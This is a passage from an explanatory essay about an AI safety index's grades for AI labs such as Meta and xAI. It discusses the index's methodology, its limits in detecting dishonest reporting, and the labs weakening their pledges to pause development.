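| xAI | D | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, gaining one of those places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who find flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. It also criticised Meta for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. None of this shows whether researchers believe Meta's benchmark scores again.

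Expert grades and public trust can move in opposite directions. Meta's grade rose between the winter and summer editions, but net trust in Meta AI fell in Morning Consult's polls in the year to April 2026. The experts were judging how well companies behave, which is closer to trustworthiness than to trust, so a company could deserve a better grade without anyone becoming more willing to rely on it.

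The grades also may not reliably show whether labs report honestly. They are based mostly on public documents and the companies' own disclosures, with a survey to fill some of the gaps. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. If a lab published a false test result and nobody noticed, the result could raise the lab's grade. Something similar happened with Siemens. In 2005, the year before the police raid, an ethical-investment research service held up the company's anti-corruption programme as a model.

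Many of the indicators have nothing to do with honest reporting. The summer edition added two, on safety incidents and military use, so part of any change in a company's grade may come from the new criteria. The experts chose their own weights. The institute keeps their individual grades secret, so readers can't tell whether all seven thought Meta had improved or only a few did. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several members of the panel share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

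The experts' most worrying finding for the return of trust was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to specified dangers. Changing a pledge openly isn't misreporting, but it makes the next promise harder to believe. In 2009 Severn Trent's chief executive could list the company's promises to its customers, regulators and investors and say it had kept them, which these AI labs can't do for their pledges to pause.

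Some of the labs now say they would pause only if their competitors did. A lab that paused alone might let a less careful rival take the lead. But the labs already had rivals when they made their original pledges, so readers may reasonably ask which other safety promises the labs would keep under competitive pressure.
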